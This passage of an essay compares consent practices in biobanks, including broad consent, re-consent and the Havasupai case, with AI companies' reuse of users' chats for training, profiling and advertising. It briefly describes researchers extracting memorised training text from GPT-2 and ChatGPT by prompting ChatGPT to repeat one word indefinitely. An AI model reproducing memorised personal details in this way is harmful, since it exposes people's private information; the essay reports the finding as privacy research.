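The rule also gives institutions a reason not to ask for broad consent. Maloy and Bass point out that if a donor declines it, the IRB can no longer waive consent for the use of her samples. If the institution never asks her, a waiver is still possible. The rule is meant to respect refusals, but it may lead institutions to give fewer people the chance to refuse.

None of this applies to a company that uses its own money to train a model on its users' chats. Even for federally supported work, the Congressional Research Service lists it as an open question whether the rule adequately protects people when researchers reuse identifiable information to develop AI. The provision is useful here mainly because it details what asking for broad consent involves.

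European law is stricter about vagueness. The European Data Protection Board, which works to keep the GDPR consistently applied, says that researchers cannot rely on broad consent to process health data for "any kind of—unspecified—future research purposes". They may be able to rely on it for different projects within a stated area, with additional safeguards. The GDPR's support for broad consent comes from a recital about scientific research, so a company that wanted to rely on it to improve a commercial chatbot would first have to show that this work is scientific research.

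### Trusting an institution

A woman can name an executor in her will without knowing which of her possessions he will sell, because she knows who he is, what the job is for and what the law forbids him to do. Defenders of broad consent think of biobanks in much the same way. *Broad consent for biobanks is best* argues that people who know a biobank's general scope can judge its overall policy, and by extension the types of research it permits. Mweemba, Musuku and colleagues (2019), in *Use of broad consent and related procedures in genomics research*, cite the term "consent for governance" for this idea. If it is right, donors can be well informed about the arrangement they are joining without knowing anything about the studies.

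Defenders also argue that the risks are low. Once a donor has given blood, later studies don't involve any further physical procedures on her. The main remaining risk is that information about her gets out or someone uses it against her, and this depends more on how the biobank guards its data than on which disease a scientist studies. The biobank can therefore explain much of the risk in advance.

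The practical argument against asking donors to approve each new use is that it could ruin the collection. Staunton and Moodley note that contacting donors again might drastically reduce the number of available samples. The remaining samples would also be skewed, because people who have died or become very ill are among the hardest to reach, and a study of a serious disease may need their samples most.

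Critics reply that nobody can be informed about a use that does not exist yet. *Ethical issues in the export, storage and reuse of human biological samples* (Tindana, Molyneux and colleagues, 2014) quotes an interview with a member of an ethics committee in Ghana, who asked, "How can that be consenting to something that I don't know." Caulfield and Murdoch add that convenience is becoming a weaker excuse, since electronic systems now let biobanks stay in touch with donors cheaply.

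The critics' objection is very strong against blanket consent, but its strength against broad consent depends on how much the future studies resemble one another. Staunton and Moodley suggest that the original consent may be informed enough if the risks and other information donors heard about also apply to later studies, but not if the studies have nothing in common. As with the Scottish syringe, a donor need not know every detail, such as which gene a laboratory will examine, but she does need to know about any use that would wrong her without her specific agreement.

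The bioethicist Christine Grady and colleagues proposed a compromise in 2015, after a workshop at the US National Institutes of Health. It has three parts: consent when donors give their samples, a system for overseeing and approving later research, and continuing communication with donors as far as possible (Segerdahl, 2015). *Workshop on the use of biospecimens calls for broad initial consent* (Zeiger, 2015) describes the evidence behind it. In surveys of more than 100,000 people around the world, most respondents wanted a say in whether researchers used their tissue but were less concerned about what research it was used for. The exceptions included cloning, commercial research and sometimes research with indigenous populations.

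Biobanks could write exceptions like these into the consent form. Overseers would check each study against the form and the donors' values, and a website could let donors follow the research, comment on it and opt out. Nobody can list every future use in advance, but the overseers would be responsible for recognising uses that donors would object to. How well this protects donors depends on whether the overseers know what donors would object to.

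### The Havasupai case

The Havasupai are a Native American tribe from the Grand Canyon. In 1989, members worried about rising diabetes approached John Martin, an anthropologist at Arizona State University, who brought in the geneticist Therese Markow. *Developing Successful Collaborative Research Partnerships with AI/AN Communities* (AI/AN means American Indian and Alaska Native) reports that about 400 members gave blood between 1990 and 1994. They signed a form that allowed researchers to "study the causes of behavioral/medical disorders", but believed the research was only about diabetes.

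The researchers did not find the genetic link to diabetes they were looking for. According to *Indigenous Peoples’ human genomic sovereignty* (2024), they abandoned that work in 1991 without telling the tribe their conclusions. Researchers then used the samples to study schizophrenia, alcoholism, inbreeding and the tribe's migration. Carletta Tilousi, a member of the tribe, found out in 2003 at a dissertation presentation. The tribe sued the following year. In April 2010 the university agreed to pay $700,000, and the tribe got its samples back. Because the parties settled, no court decided what the donors had permitted.

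Accounts of the case differ. *Indigenous Peoples’ human genomic sovereignty* says that about 230 people donated blood in two rounds, and that the researchers mentioned only diabetes and never sought written informed consent. In both accounts, the donors thought they were giving blood for diabetes research.

Read literally, the form covers the later work on schizophrenia and alcoholism, which are arguably behavioural disorders, but not the work on migration. The form was only part of the evidence about what the donors permitted. Members of the tribe had approached the university about diabetes, and the tribal council had authorised research on diabetes. On Dougherty's account of consent, a researcher would have to weigh this evidence against one vague phrase in the form. The researchers could also have asked the tribe, since it was small and they knew where to find it.

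The university's ethics committee (IRB) had approved studies of both diabetes and schizophrenia, according to *Designing Inclusive HPV Cancer Vaccines and Increasing Uptake among Native Americans*. But mental illness carried a heavy stigma in the tribe, and members insisted that they would have refused to take part in research on it. The migration studies offended them because, as the law professor Hank Greely explains in *The Ethics of Our Inquiry*, the Havasupai knew that their ancestors had been created in the canyon, whereas the research concerned origins in Asia. A committee looking for risks to individual donors could easily miss both problems, but one with Havasupai members probably would have noticed them.

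Removing the donors' names would not have solved this, because the findings were about the tribe. *Secondary uses and the governance of de-identified data* argues more generally that research on samples without names can still stigmatise a group that remains identifiable.

The university could at least return the blood. In Texas, the health department had to destroy more than 5 million blood samples from newborns under a 2010 settlement with five parents, who had sued because nobody had obtained consent. An AI company that lost a similar case could delete the chats, but it might also have to withdraw the models trained on them.

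### What donors say

In interviews, donors and patients often support reuse, but nearly always with conditions. Van Gils-Schmidt and colleagues interviewed 22 members and representatives of German patient organisations in 2022 and 2023. The interviewees mostly approved of reusing data under rules other than broad consent, though at first they had seemed to agree with broad consent itself. They disliked getting less information under broad consent, and thought it lacked a concrete aim and lasted too long. Many saw sharing data as a way of giving something back to other patients. One wanted something in return for giving up data permanently, at least to be told which research project received it. The members already took part in patient registries, so other patients may well be less trusting.

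The Zambian study by Mweemba and colleagues included 18 participants, or relatives of participants, in genetic research on rheumatic heart disease, and three people who had refused to join. Most found broad consent reasonable if researchers explained why they were keeping the samples. Some wanted later research to stay close to the original disease. Others feared that someone would sell their blood.

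Under that project's consent form, anyone who took part also had to agree to share their genetic information for other research. Some had joined hoping to see specialists or get surgery, which Zambian patients could not normally obtain. AI companies also attach a further use to something people want, but people are under much less pressure to use a chatbot than these participants were to join the project.

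Maxwell and colleagues asked about agreement as well as understanding in their 52 interviews in Colombia and Nicaragua. They first explained the consent form until people could describe its ideas in their own words. Support for sharing then depended on whether people trusted the research team and believed that sharing could lead to new vaccines or treatments. People also wanted to know who would use their samples in future, and for what. The team belonged to long-running studies and saw or telephoned families regularly, and trust of that kind does not automatically extend to a stranger who receives the samples ten years later.

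Surveys give mixed results on whether people accept blanket consent. Caulfield and Murdoch quote a 2016 study in which nearly 44 per cent of a nationally representative US sample found it unacceptable, and 38 per cent thought it the worst of the policies offered. They also report that 68 per cent of people in a 2016 study were willing to give blanket consent, falling to 55 per cent if companies might patent and profit from the results. If the 44 and 68 per cent figures hold for the same population, at least 12 per cent would give consent they consider unacceptable, which would make a signature poor evidence that the signer approves of the policy.

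People also disagree about letting a committee decide for them, though such oversight can make broad consent safer. *Research participants’ perceptions and views on consent for biobank research* describes one study in which 85.9 per cent of participants accepted having a committee decide, and another in which 59.8 per cent of 279 participants wanted some limit on their consent. In a small South African study cited by Staunton and Moodley, half did not want an ethics committee to consent on their behalf.

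A survey in Iowa is closer to the situation of chatbot users. *Lessons from HeLa Cells* reports that researchers telephoned 751 adults about a proposed biobank for samples left over from treatment, which the hospital would otherwise throw away. Once the woman has sent her email, her chat about her miscarriage is similar to these samples, because she produced it to get help and no longer needs it. Sixty-seven per cent of respondents preferred an opt-in system and 18 per cent preferred an opt-out. Most respondents were white, female and relatively well off, so other groups might answer differently.

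### A biobank and a chatbot compared

AI companies describe the reuse of chats in similarly general terms, as Amazon does in its notice about improving its services. The table compares this kind of clause with broad consent as a well-run biobank would practise it.

| Condition | Broad consent in a biobank | A chatbot's clause about improving services |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on purpose | A stated field, such as health-related research at UK Biobank | Anything that improves the company's services |
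| Independent review | An ethics committee usually checks each new use | The company decides, though regulators may investigate |
| Withdrawal | Donors can stop future use of samples and data that still identify them | Users can often opt out of future training, but existing models keep what they have learned |
| Public benefit | It is the reason for asking | It may follow, but the clause does not require it |
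| Commercial use | Under the Common Rule, the form must mention possible profit where relevant | The use is commercial from the start |

UK Biobank's donors agree to "health-related research", even "after my incapacity or death". That purpose is very wide, but it doesn't cover a supermarket using the data to plan its marketing. "Improving our services" excludes much less, because the company can add services. If it starts to sell software for screening job applicants, improving that software also counts as improving its services. The clause is therefore close to blanket consent for whatever the company does itself.

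Still, improving the chatbot is closer to the woman's reason for using it than much biobank research is to what its donors came for. It is also the kind of further use that Martin's respondents welcomed once names were removed. A company would have a much stronger case if its clause covered only the assistant she was using rather than any future product.

The two differ most in independent review. At an AI company, the people who decide whether a new use fits the clause work for the business that gains from it. Biobanks' committees are not perfectly independent either, and Arizona State's IRB shows the risk of relying on one too heavily. But a committee that can refuse a use is better than none, and it would not have to inspect every training run. It could approve kinds of use, such as teaching a model to respond better to grief, and ask users what they object to.

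Withdrawing consent is simpler in one way for chatbot users, who often have a setting for it, than for biobank donors, who may have forgotten that they ever signed a form. But a biobank can leave a donor's sample out of its next study, while a company goes on using a model it has already trained on someone's chats.

A better assistant benefits the public too, but a company can keep most of what it learns inside a product that it sells, whereas a biobank makes its samples available to outside scientists, who normally publish their findings. A developer that publishes its models for anyone to use can make a stronger claim to public benefit. Neither kind of developer can assume that people who would help other patients would be as generous to a business. In a 2012 survey of 1,201 people in Alberta, cited by Caulfield and Murdoch, 45.1 per cent had a great deal of trust in university-funded researchers,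 compared with 19.5 per cent for university researchers funded by industry and 6 per cent for biobank research done by industry.

Commercial use does not by itself invalidate consent. Biobanks also work with companies, which are needed to manufacture medicines, and people know that AI providers are businesses. But the profit motive gives a company a reason to interpret its own consent clause broadly, which makes independent review more important.

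The practical argument for asking only once is also much weaker for chatbots. Biobanks struggle to find their donors, but an AI company can reach its users whenever they log in, and could ask about a new purpose with a single notice.

The usual clause thus lacks the limits and independent review that distinguish broad consent from blanket consent. People can give blanket consent, as someone does by posting a recipe online with the note "do whatever you like with this." But anyone relying on blanket consent needs clear evidence that the person meant to go that far. The woman accepted a general clause along with everything else, which is not clear evidence that she meant to allow any use of what she said about her miscarriage.

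A company could ask a user for genuine broad consent. It could ask to use her chats for the next two years to make the assistant more accurate and considerate, and promise not to use them for any other product. It could also promise that an outside panel will have to approve each new kind of use and publish its decisions. She could understand and answer that request without knowing how model training works.

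### One message among millions

Developers can reply that these conditions are excessive because training has little effect on any single user. A model learns from the writing of millions of people, so it would almost certainly behave the same way without the woman's message, and nobody at the company is trying to learn anything about her. Developers can add that US researchers may study blood samples without consent once they have removed the names, and ask why a company that removes names from chats should have to do more.

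The reply is right about the usual effect of training, which supports a lighter form of consent. Low risk is one of the main reasons for accepting broad consent in biobanks. If training rarely affects anyone individually, a company does not need to describe every training run or ask permission for each one.

But the reply does not cover human review. A contractor reads one conversation at a time, and that reading is no less intrusive because millions of other conversations exist. An effect that is small on average can also be large for a few people, such as someone whose words a model memorises and repeats. And the woman may object even if the use never harms her, as she might if a stranger read her diary and then forgot it.

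By the same reasoning, if her message makes no noticeable difference to the model, the company loses almost nothing by leaving it out when she refuses. A developer may answer that the loss would be serious if everyone refused. That is true, but a developer who adds up users' contributions must also add up the effects on users. The findings that members of the Havasupai tribe resented came from the whole collection of samples, since no single sample could have shown much about the tribe's history.

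The comparison with hospitals is stronger, since it would be odd to demand more of a chatbot company than of a hospital that handles the same facts. But the comparison may show that the US rule is too lax. The Congressional Research Service notes that some commentators doubt whether the rule's definition of identifiable information still protects privacy, because AI and other new technologies make it easier to identify people from their data. The same doubt applies to chats. And when the rule lets researchers proceed without asking, it exempts them from needing consent rather than treating the donors as having given it.

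One blood sample also makes very little difference to a large genetic study. Biobanks that rely on broad consent still ask donors for consent, but they have taken this as a reason to ask once instead of for every study.

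## When must people be asked again, and how?

A biobank or company that wants to go beyond the limits of broad consent has to ask again. Wallace, Gourna and colleagues (2015), in *Respecting Autonomy Over Time*, reviewed the policies and studies on re-consent in long-running health research and found no agreed definition of it. Some projects repeat the whole consent process, and anyone who refuses has to leave, while others ask about one new use and let people who refuse carry on as before. People answer the second kind of request more honestly because they lose nothing by refusing.

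### What should prompt a new request?

Official guidance is vague about when researchers should ask for consent again. The Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences tells investigators to do so when the conditions or procedures of a study change materially, and periodically in long studies. The US office that oversees research on people suggests repeating consent if the study's design or risks have changed or a substantial time has passed. Researchers have to decide for themselves what counts as material or substantial.

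Researchers may need to ask people for consent again when a project takes on a new purpose or a new risk. Examples in Wallace and colleagues' review include studying an unrelated condition, adding genetic tests to a project that had none, and taking up a controversial subject such as violent behaviour. Genetic tests bring a new risk because genetic data can identify a person without her name and can reveal facts about relatives who never consented. Researchers don't need to ask again about minor changes that add no risk.

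A new recipient can matter more to people than a new purpose. *Evaluating the Consent Preferences of UK Research Volunteers* found that 58 per cent would let researchers reuse their DNA without contacting them if the same researcher was studying the same disease. This fell to 44 per cent if the same researcher studied a different disease, and to 31 per cent if a different researcher studied the same disease. The ChatGPT users in Tran and colleagues' study, however, rated all recipients about equally. This may be because research volunteers, unlike ChatGPT users, have usually met the people they are trusting.

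All three triggers can apply to the woman who asked for help with an email after her miscarriage. Her provider changes the recipient if it starts sending chats to outside contractors, and it changes the purpose if it introduces advertising. If it discovers that its models can reproduce passages from their training text, it has learned of a risk she could not have considered when she agreed.

A person whose parents consented for her as a child can decide for herself once she grows up, even if the use stays the same. For *Re-consent practices in biobanks in Japan*, Terui-Kohbata, Ueda and Yoshida (2025) sent a questionnaire to 41 biobanks, of which 21 replied. About 71 per cent of the respondents thought re-consent necessary, but only three of the 12 biobanks that held children's samples had obtained it. The numbers are small, and the respondents were mostly managers and coordinators. Difficulty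 and expense probably explain much of the gap between opinion and practice. Japanese guidelines also don't explicitly require re-consent while research stays within the broad consent that the parents gave.

Former child patients may not know they have a decision to make. Terui-Kohbata and colleagues cite interviews with 30 young Australians who had cancer as children. Sixty per cent thought biobanks should ask again in adulthood, but 70 per cent had not known their tissue was being stored. A teenager who confides in a chatbot is more likely to remember doing so. A company that trains on teenagers' chats and knows their dates of birth could stop using a user's old chats when she turns 18, and resume only if she agrees.

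### What happens when researchers ask

The Adult Changes in Thought (ACT) study follows older Americans to learn about ageing and dementia. When it joined a federally funded genetics project, its researchers had to deposit participants' data in a national database that other researchers could use. The original consent did not cover this, so an ethics board required them to ask participants for consent again. They contacted 1,340 people, of whom 1,159 (86 per cent) agreed and 152 (11 per cent) declined. The other 29 were ineligible.

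Ludman and colleagues (2010) then surveyed 365 of the people who had agreed. Ninety per cent said it was important that the researchers had asked them. An opt-out would have been unacceptable to 40 per cent, and notification alone to 67 per cent. The survey left out everyone who had refused, so it probably understates how many participants wanted a say. Its main finding is that people may be willing to share their data and still object if nobody asks. Most respondents could have accepted an opt-out, however, so the survey doesn't support a rule that only opt-in shows respect.

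Other people find such requests tiresome. In a study of cancer patients who had given tissue, 58 per cent called re-consent a waste of time and money, but 51.7 per cent said it would make them feel respected and involved, so some evidently held both views.

The table shows four further exercises from Wallace and colleagues' review. The last row comes from *Re-contacting participants for inclusion in the database of Genotypes and Phenotypes (dbGaP)* (2014). Cote, Harrison and colleagues wanted to add data from three finished studies to dbGaP, which ACT also used.

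| Project | What was new | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive Function and Ageing Study, UK | A fuller explanation of how the study used samples and data | 197 of 224 agreed (88%), some through a representative |
| Prostate cancer project, UK | Research on any disease instead of only cancer | 77 of 79 men agreed at one site, 269 of 313 at another |
| MONICA, an international study of heart disease | Genetic research | 93% agreed to academic research, 91% to commercial research |
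| HUNT 2, Norway | Research on how genes work | 1.9% of 61,426 people withdrew |
| Lung cancer studies, Detroit | Deposit in the national database | 775 of 1,833 agreed in writing (42%) |

The Norwegian result is the least informative because it counts only withdrawals, so it doesn't separate people who threw the letter away from people who read it and approved.

Asking still matters even when most people agree. Wallace and colleagues point out that people may agree because they were asked, in which case the same people might resent a project that went ahead without asking them. Asking also protects the minority who refuse. If the ACT researchers had not asked, they would have shared the data of 152 people who did not want that.

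The Detroit exercise shows how much money and effort it can take to ask people again. Some participants had not heard from the researchers for ten years, and the team could not find 37 per cent of those it tried to reach. Another 14 per cent said they would return the form but never did. Only 5 per cent refused. The team spent about $47.60 on each person it tried to contact and, according to a sample of call records, made 8.6 telephone calls for every consent.

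It also skewed the sample. The team reached 72 per cent of the white participants but 56 per cent of the Black participants, and 68 per cent of the women but 49 per cent of the men. Among those reached, neither race nor sex made a significant difference to the answer, so the bias came mainly from losing touch with people.

An AI company avoids most of this cost with its current users, but it cannot easily ask people who have stopped using the service. Refusals may also introduce a different kind of bias. If people who write about grief refuse to let their conversations be used for training more often than people who write computer code, the next model will learn less about grief. The company could invite volunteers to contribute the kinds of conversations it lacks.

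### Anthropic's switch in 2025

King and colleagues record that, until September 2025, Anthropic's policy was to train on consumers' chats only if they had explicitly opted in. On 28 August 2025, the company announced that it would train on them unless users opted out. Training was a new purpose for most of these chats, so Anthropic had good reason to ask users again. It did, and the dispute is about how it asked.

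The Decoder's *Anthropic uses a questionable dark pattern to obtain user consent* describes the screen that existing users saw. It had a large black "Accept" button and a faint "Not now". The training switch was small and already on, with wording that began "You can help". Users who pressed "Accept" without changing the switch accepted the new terms and left training on.

Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* records that the company moved the deadline from 28 September to 8 October. According to Anthropic, users who had not chosen by the deadline had to do so before they could go on using Claude, so someone who ignored the notice and never came back permitted nothing. The Decoder is therefore not quite right to state that anyone who failed to opt out in time would be allowing training.

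The change covered the Free, Pro and Max plans, including their use for coding. It did not cover accounts under commercial terms, such as those for businesses, governments and education. If the woman had written her email from a commercial account provided by her employer, the change would not have affected her.

It applied only to chats that users started or resumed after accepting. This respected the promise under which people had written their old conversations, but resuming a chat is a weak sign that someone means to give up that protection. Suppose the woman described her miscarriage in June 2025 and reopened the chat in November to change the date of her return to work. Anthropic says that training may use "the entire related conversation", which would appear to include what she wrote in June. Few people would expect changing a date to have that effect.

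Anyone who allowed training also accepted that Anthropic would keep the chats for up to five years instead of 30 days. The company says the longer period helps it develop models and improve safety. It needs to keep chats to train on them, but a user might be glad to contribute to the next model without leaving years of conversations in storage, where a hacker could steal them or a court could order their release. She can delete individual chats but can't set a shorter retention period. Christakis recommends that retention not depend on the training choice.

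Anthropic gave two main reasons for the change. It said real conversations would improve Claude's coding, analysis and reasoning, and would help its safety systems catch scams and abuse while flagging fewer harmless chats. The safety reason is somewhat persuasive, because a system needs examples of harmless chats to learn not to flag them. But one switch controlled both uses, so users could not allow their chats to be used for safety without also allowing them to be used to improve Claude's abilities.

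The Decoder calls the screen a dark pattern, a design that steers people towards a choice they might not otherwise make, and says it clearly fails the European rule against pre-ticked boxes. The legal criticism depends on Anthropic relying on consent in Europe. Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, notes that the revised terms also cite a "legitimate interest" in making sure AI has a positive impact on society, and a company that relies on that ground does not need consent.

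The Decoder makes a strong case against the design. Anthropic told users openly, by email and on screen, and required an answer, but that answer is good evidence only that a user saw the notice. Two buttons of equal size, one to allow training and one to refuse it, would have shown what users wanted, though fewer would probably have agreed.

### Quiet changes to the terms

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, had already warned in the full heading of *AI (and other) Companies* (2024) that quietly changing terms of service could be unfair or deceptive. According to Consumer Finance Monitor (2024), the FTC was concerned about companies that begin sharing data or using it to train AI, and tell people only through a "surreptitious, retroactive amendment" to their terms or privacy policy.

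The FTC had acted on this view a year earlier, in 2023, when it charged 1Health.io, a genetic testing firm formerly known as Vitagene, with changing its privacy policy retroactively without adequately notifying customers whose data it already held or obtaining their consent. Under the settlement, 1Health may not share health data with third parties without customers' "affirmative express consent". The requirement covers data that customers provided before the change as well as after it, according to NutraIngredients' *FTC settles case on privacy, security of genetic information with1Health.io* (2023).

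Anthropic's switch wasn't quiet, and it was retroactive only for resumed chats, so it seems to fall outside the warning. The warning also does little about companies that never promised anything. OpenAI, as The Decoder points out, had trained on ChatGPT conversations by default from the start, so it had no promise to break. A rule that only holds companies to their promises gives new companies a reason to promise as little as possible. VentureBeat doubted the warning because it came too late to stop changes companies had already made.

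### Why permission is hard to take back

When a donor withdraws, a biobank can destroy her remaining blood. But Wallace and colleagues note that it may be too late once researchers have used up the sample or passed it on, and that a biobank cannot tell which sample to remove once it has anonymised them.

Opting out of training does not change existing models. Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?* says the company will then exclude a user's stored chats from future training, but will not remove them from training that has already begun.

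This is because each training example changes the model's internal numbers in a way that depends on the examples before it. By the end, no particular set of numbers comes from the woman's message alone, so an engineer can't remove it the way they would delete a file.

Machine unlearning is the attempt to remove the influence of particular examples from a trained model. The only certain method is to retrain the model without them. For a large model this costs far too much to do each time someone withdraws consent, so in practice a developer would have to collect the requests and leave the data out of its next model.

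Methods that need less computing power adjust the finished model until it stops producing the unwanted material. They are most useful when the target is specific, such as a memorised passage, because the developer can then test for it. For most users, there would be no such passage to test for. Proving that nothing is left is much harder, because a model that no longer repeats a passage in answer to ordinary questions may do so again after further training or in response to a carefully worded prompt. A filter can also block certain outputs, but it doesn't change the model.

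Regulators can also take the more drastic step of ordering deletion. King and colleagues report that the FTC has made three companies delete both the personal data they had used to train AI and the resulting algorithms. None of the three was a large developer of language models. It would be disproportionate to delete a model that hundreds of millions of people use just because some of them withdrew consent, but deletion may be a fair remedy when a company had no right to most of its data.

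Nobody retracts a study of heart disease because one biobank donor later withdraws. Developers can argue that they likewise shouldn't have to undo training when a user withdraws. The comparison is reasonable for most chats, which have only a faint influence on the model. It fails when a model has memorised someone's words, because a published study almost never contains a donor's own record, while a company may keep running such a model for years.

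Because withdrawing consent achieves so little after training, the first request matters more. Telling users that they can change their choice at any time is accurate, but it may lead them to treat the decision as reversible. A company could make it more reversible by waiting, say, 60 days before it trains on any chat and telling users the date. Someone who wrote in distress could then withdraw the chat before it was used for training.

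### Better ways to ask

Tiered consent replaces one switch with several. The woman might let the company use her chats to improve its safety checks but refuse training and human review. Few biobanks work this way. In *Data in question*, a survey of European biobank professionals, only 9.5 per cent said their donors could choose what to be involved in, though a third thought donors should be able to choose how biobanks reuse their data. Users have a few more decisions to make, and developers have to record which permissions apply to each chat. Tiered consent doesn't help people who accept whatever the screen offers, so each switch's default setting still matters.

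Dynamic consent uses a website or an app where people can see what researchers are doing, answer requests about new projects and change their minds. Terui-Kohbata and colleagues report that no biobank in Japan has adopted such tools, though biobanks in other countries have. According to Wallace and colleagues, the tools are hard to add to existing projects, and only some participants will be willing to use them, which could make the remaining sample less representative. AI companies already have user accounts and settings pages, but they would also need to tell people how their chats had been used, for instance that a chat from March was used to train a model released in September. To do this, they would have to keep records linking each chat to its author, which is itself a privacy risk.

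Meta-consent asks people how they want to give consent in future. For each kind of data or research, a person can choose to be asked every time, agree to a broad category, agree to everything or refuse everything. *Eliciting meta consent for future secondary research use of health data* (Ploug and Holm, 2017) tested the idea with a smartphone app in Denmark. Of the 1,000 adults invited, 221 completed the test. The table shows what they chose for two kinds of research.

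| Choice | Public research | Private commercial research |
|---|---|---|
| Ask every time | 29.9% | 62.0% |
| Broad consent | 23.5% | 18.6% |
| Always allow | 45.2% | 15.4% |
| Never allow | 1.4% | 4.1% |

Half of the app's users finished in under four and a half minutes. More than three-quarters found the choices easy to understand, and 89 per cent thought it important to offer them to citizens. But Ploug and Holm did not test whether people had understood the choices, and the respondents were better educated than Danes in general. Most of the people they invited never opened the app, so a real system would need a rule for people who don't respond.

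Meta-consent also doesn't solve the problem of unknown uses, an objection that *Ethical Issues in Consent for the Reuse of Data* attributes to Manson. Ploug and Holm reply that anyone who wants more information can choose to be asked each time. The burden on an AI company would depend on what "each time" meant. If most users felt about training as these Danes felt about commercial research, asking once for each new model would be manageable, but if asked in every chat, users would soon click the question away out of habit.

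A company could also ask during the conversation, when the user knows exactly what she has disclosed. In the closest test, Nezhad and colleagues showed students a panel before they sent personal details. The panel made the students more careful, but it did not include a request for permission to reuse anything. Christakis similarly proposes that companies notify users when a conversation goes to human review, and that they disclose data sharing with another service at the moment it happens. These are notices rather than requests for permission, and he has not tested them.

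Timing would be the main difficulty. Asking for training rights just after the woman has described her miscarriage would be crass, and she might agree only to get back to her email. The company could wait until she has her draft, then ask about that chat alone and treat closing the window as a refusal. Frequent requests would still interrupt people and get them used to answering without reading. Asking only about plainly sensitive conversations would make sense, but the company would then need software to identify them.

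Christakis's main proposal, Sealed Mode, avoids most of these questions by ruling out the further uses. It would be a separate, clearly labelled part of a chatbot for sensitive subjects, beginning with health. The company would not train on what people wrote there or use it for advertising, and it would delete conversations quickly. Staff would not read random samples. They could see a conversation only in exceptional cases, such as an imminent threat of self-harm, and the system would log each access. With the user's permission, the assistant could remember her conditions and medicines, but only inside the sealed part. This goes further than today's temporary chats, which keep a conversation out of the user's history but rarely protect it from staff, and don't save details that might be useful next time.

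Nobody has tested Sealed Mode as a whole, but companies already run some of the technology it needs. Apple's Private Cloud Compute, launched in 2024, processes AI requests on protected hardware and stores nothing afterwards. Meta's Private Processing, launched in 2025, applies AI to WhatsApp messages in a system designed so that not even WhatsApp can read them. These examples show that private processing is possible for very many people. But Apple's system keeps no data, so it does not show that a company can store a health profile safely.

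Christakis acknowledges that his proposals may raise costs, slow the service, limit its features or reduce the quality of the model. Developers would also lose the conversations from which they could learn most about helping people in trouble. Because people might use a sealed space to hide abuse, he suggests that the assistant answer only questions about health and wellbeing there and refuse or redirect the rest.

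That restriction could shut out the woman. Her message is about a miscarriage, but she wants an email to her manager, and a strict system might send her back to the ordinary chat to write it. She would also have to know that the sealed part existed before she started typing, but many people come to a painful subject halfway through a conversation about something else. A developer could deal with both problems by letting users seal any conversation at any point, including what they had already written, but this would make abuse harder to prevent.

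Christakis leaves open who would check that a company kept to the rules. The possibilities range from the company's own declaration to certification by a regulator. A declaration would be quickest to introduce, but the woman would be relying on a promise, much as she does now.

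## Does permission to train also cover profiling and advertising?

Suppose the woman who asked for help with an email after her miscarriage finds the training switch, understands it and leaves it on, so she has permitted training. The company then uses the same chats to choose advertisements for her. It argues that she has already agreed to let it use her chats to improve its services, and that training and choosing advertisements both do this.

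Training uses her words very differently from profiling and advertising. To train a model, a company has it predict the text of a huge number of conversations, piece by piece, and corrects its errors. Her message accounts for a tiny share of the corrections, the finished model answers everyone, and the company never needs to know who she is.

To profile a user, a system draws conclusions from her conversation, such as "recently lost a pregnancy", and stores them under her account. When she next opens the app, the system uses them to decide what to show her. A company can strip names from training text and still train on it, but a profile is useless unless it is linked to the right person.

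Profiling is easier to undo than training. According to OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT*, users can delete the data the company uses to choose advertisements, and OpenAI removes it from its servers within about 30 days. Someone who worries most about permanence might therefore refuse only training, while someone who dreads an advertisement reminding them of a loss might refuse only profiling.

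Training can still expose an individual if the model memorises what she wrote. In 2021, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues got GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, to reproduce hundreds of passages from its training text, some containing names and contact details. In 2023, Milad Nasr, Carlini and others asked ChatGPT to repeat one word for ever. It eventually began to produce training text instead, and about 17 per cent of the outputs they tested contained memorised personal details.

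Both experiments recovered text from the internet rather than users' chats. Outsiders cannot easily run the same test on chats, because they don't know which ones a company trained on and have nothing to compare the output with. Models are much more likely to memorise passages that occur many times, and the woman wrote her email once, so her risk is probably small. Christakis recommends that companies publish their safeguards against this kind of reproduction and the remaining risk, which would let users judge the risk themselves.

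### Conclusions the user never typed

A profile can contain things that its subject never said. Robin Staab and colleagues showed in 2023 that language models could use ordinary Reddit comments to work out where people lived, how old they were and what they earned. In one example, a commuter complains about waiting to make a "hook turn", a manoeuvre associated with Melbourne, and the model names the city. The woman's message doesn't mention her age or whether she hopes to get pregnant again, but a system could make a reasonable guess at both.

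Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs*, tested how much a model could infer about a person from a single conversation. Real conversations seldom come with verified facts about the speaker, so they simulated conversations using 240 profiles from a US government health survey, divided equally between people with low, moderate and serious distress. Claude Sonnet 4.6 played each person and was told to treat personal information as private and not to volunteer it. GPT-5.4 played a supportive chatbot without seeing the profile. GPT-5.4 then read each transcript and, for each of 21 traits, made up to three guesses if it found evidence.

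It found evidence for nine traits in the average conversation. Its first guess was right 76.5 per cent of the time, and at least one of its guesses was right 94.3 per cent of the time. Counting only first guesses, it got about seven of the 21 traits right per person. More distressed people were no more exposed than others, and longer conversations revealed only slightly more. The table shows some of the results.

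| Trait | Conversations with a guess, out of 240 | First guess correct |
|---|---|---|
| Past or present mental health conditions | 234 | 94.9% |
| Counselling in the past year | 223 | 91.9% |
| Severity of depression | 206 | 72.8% |
| How often the person gets emotional support | 164 | 39.6% |
| Whether the person is a parent | 117 | 93.2% |
| Age | 113 | 86.7% |
| Occupation | 108 | 64.8% |
| Sexual orientation | 43 | 93.0% |
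| Pregnancy | 0 | – |

The study is better evidence of how full a profile one chat can yield than of how well models detect hidden facts. Wang and colleagues counted stated and inferred traits in the same way, and a mention of "my therapist" leaves little to infer. Some of the accuracy is also unimpressive. For example, a model that always guessed "straight" would do about as well on sexual orientation, because most American adults are straight.

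Wang and colleagues also compared the artificial conversations with transcripts of real counselling sessions. Both revealed about nine traits on average, but the traits differed. The model found evidence of how severe a person's depression was in 86 per cent of the artificial conversations and 27 per cent of the real ones. For pregnancy, the figures were zero and 28 per cent. The study therefore probably overstates how much chats reveal about mental health and understates how much they reveal about matters like the woman's. Nobody could check the model's guesses about the real speakers, because the transcripts came without profiles.

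Suppose the woman mentions that she isn't sleeping and has stopped seeing friends, and the system infers that she is depressed, which has not yet occurred to her. It is unclear whether she can have consented to disclose a fact that she did not know she was disclosing.

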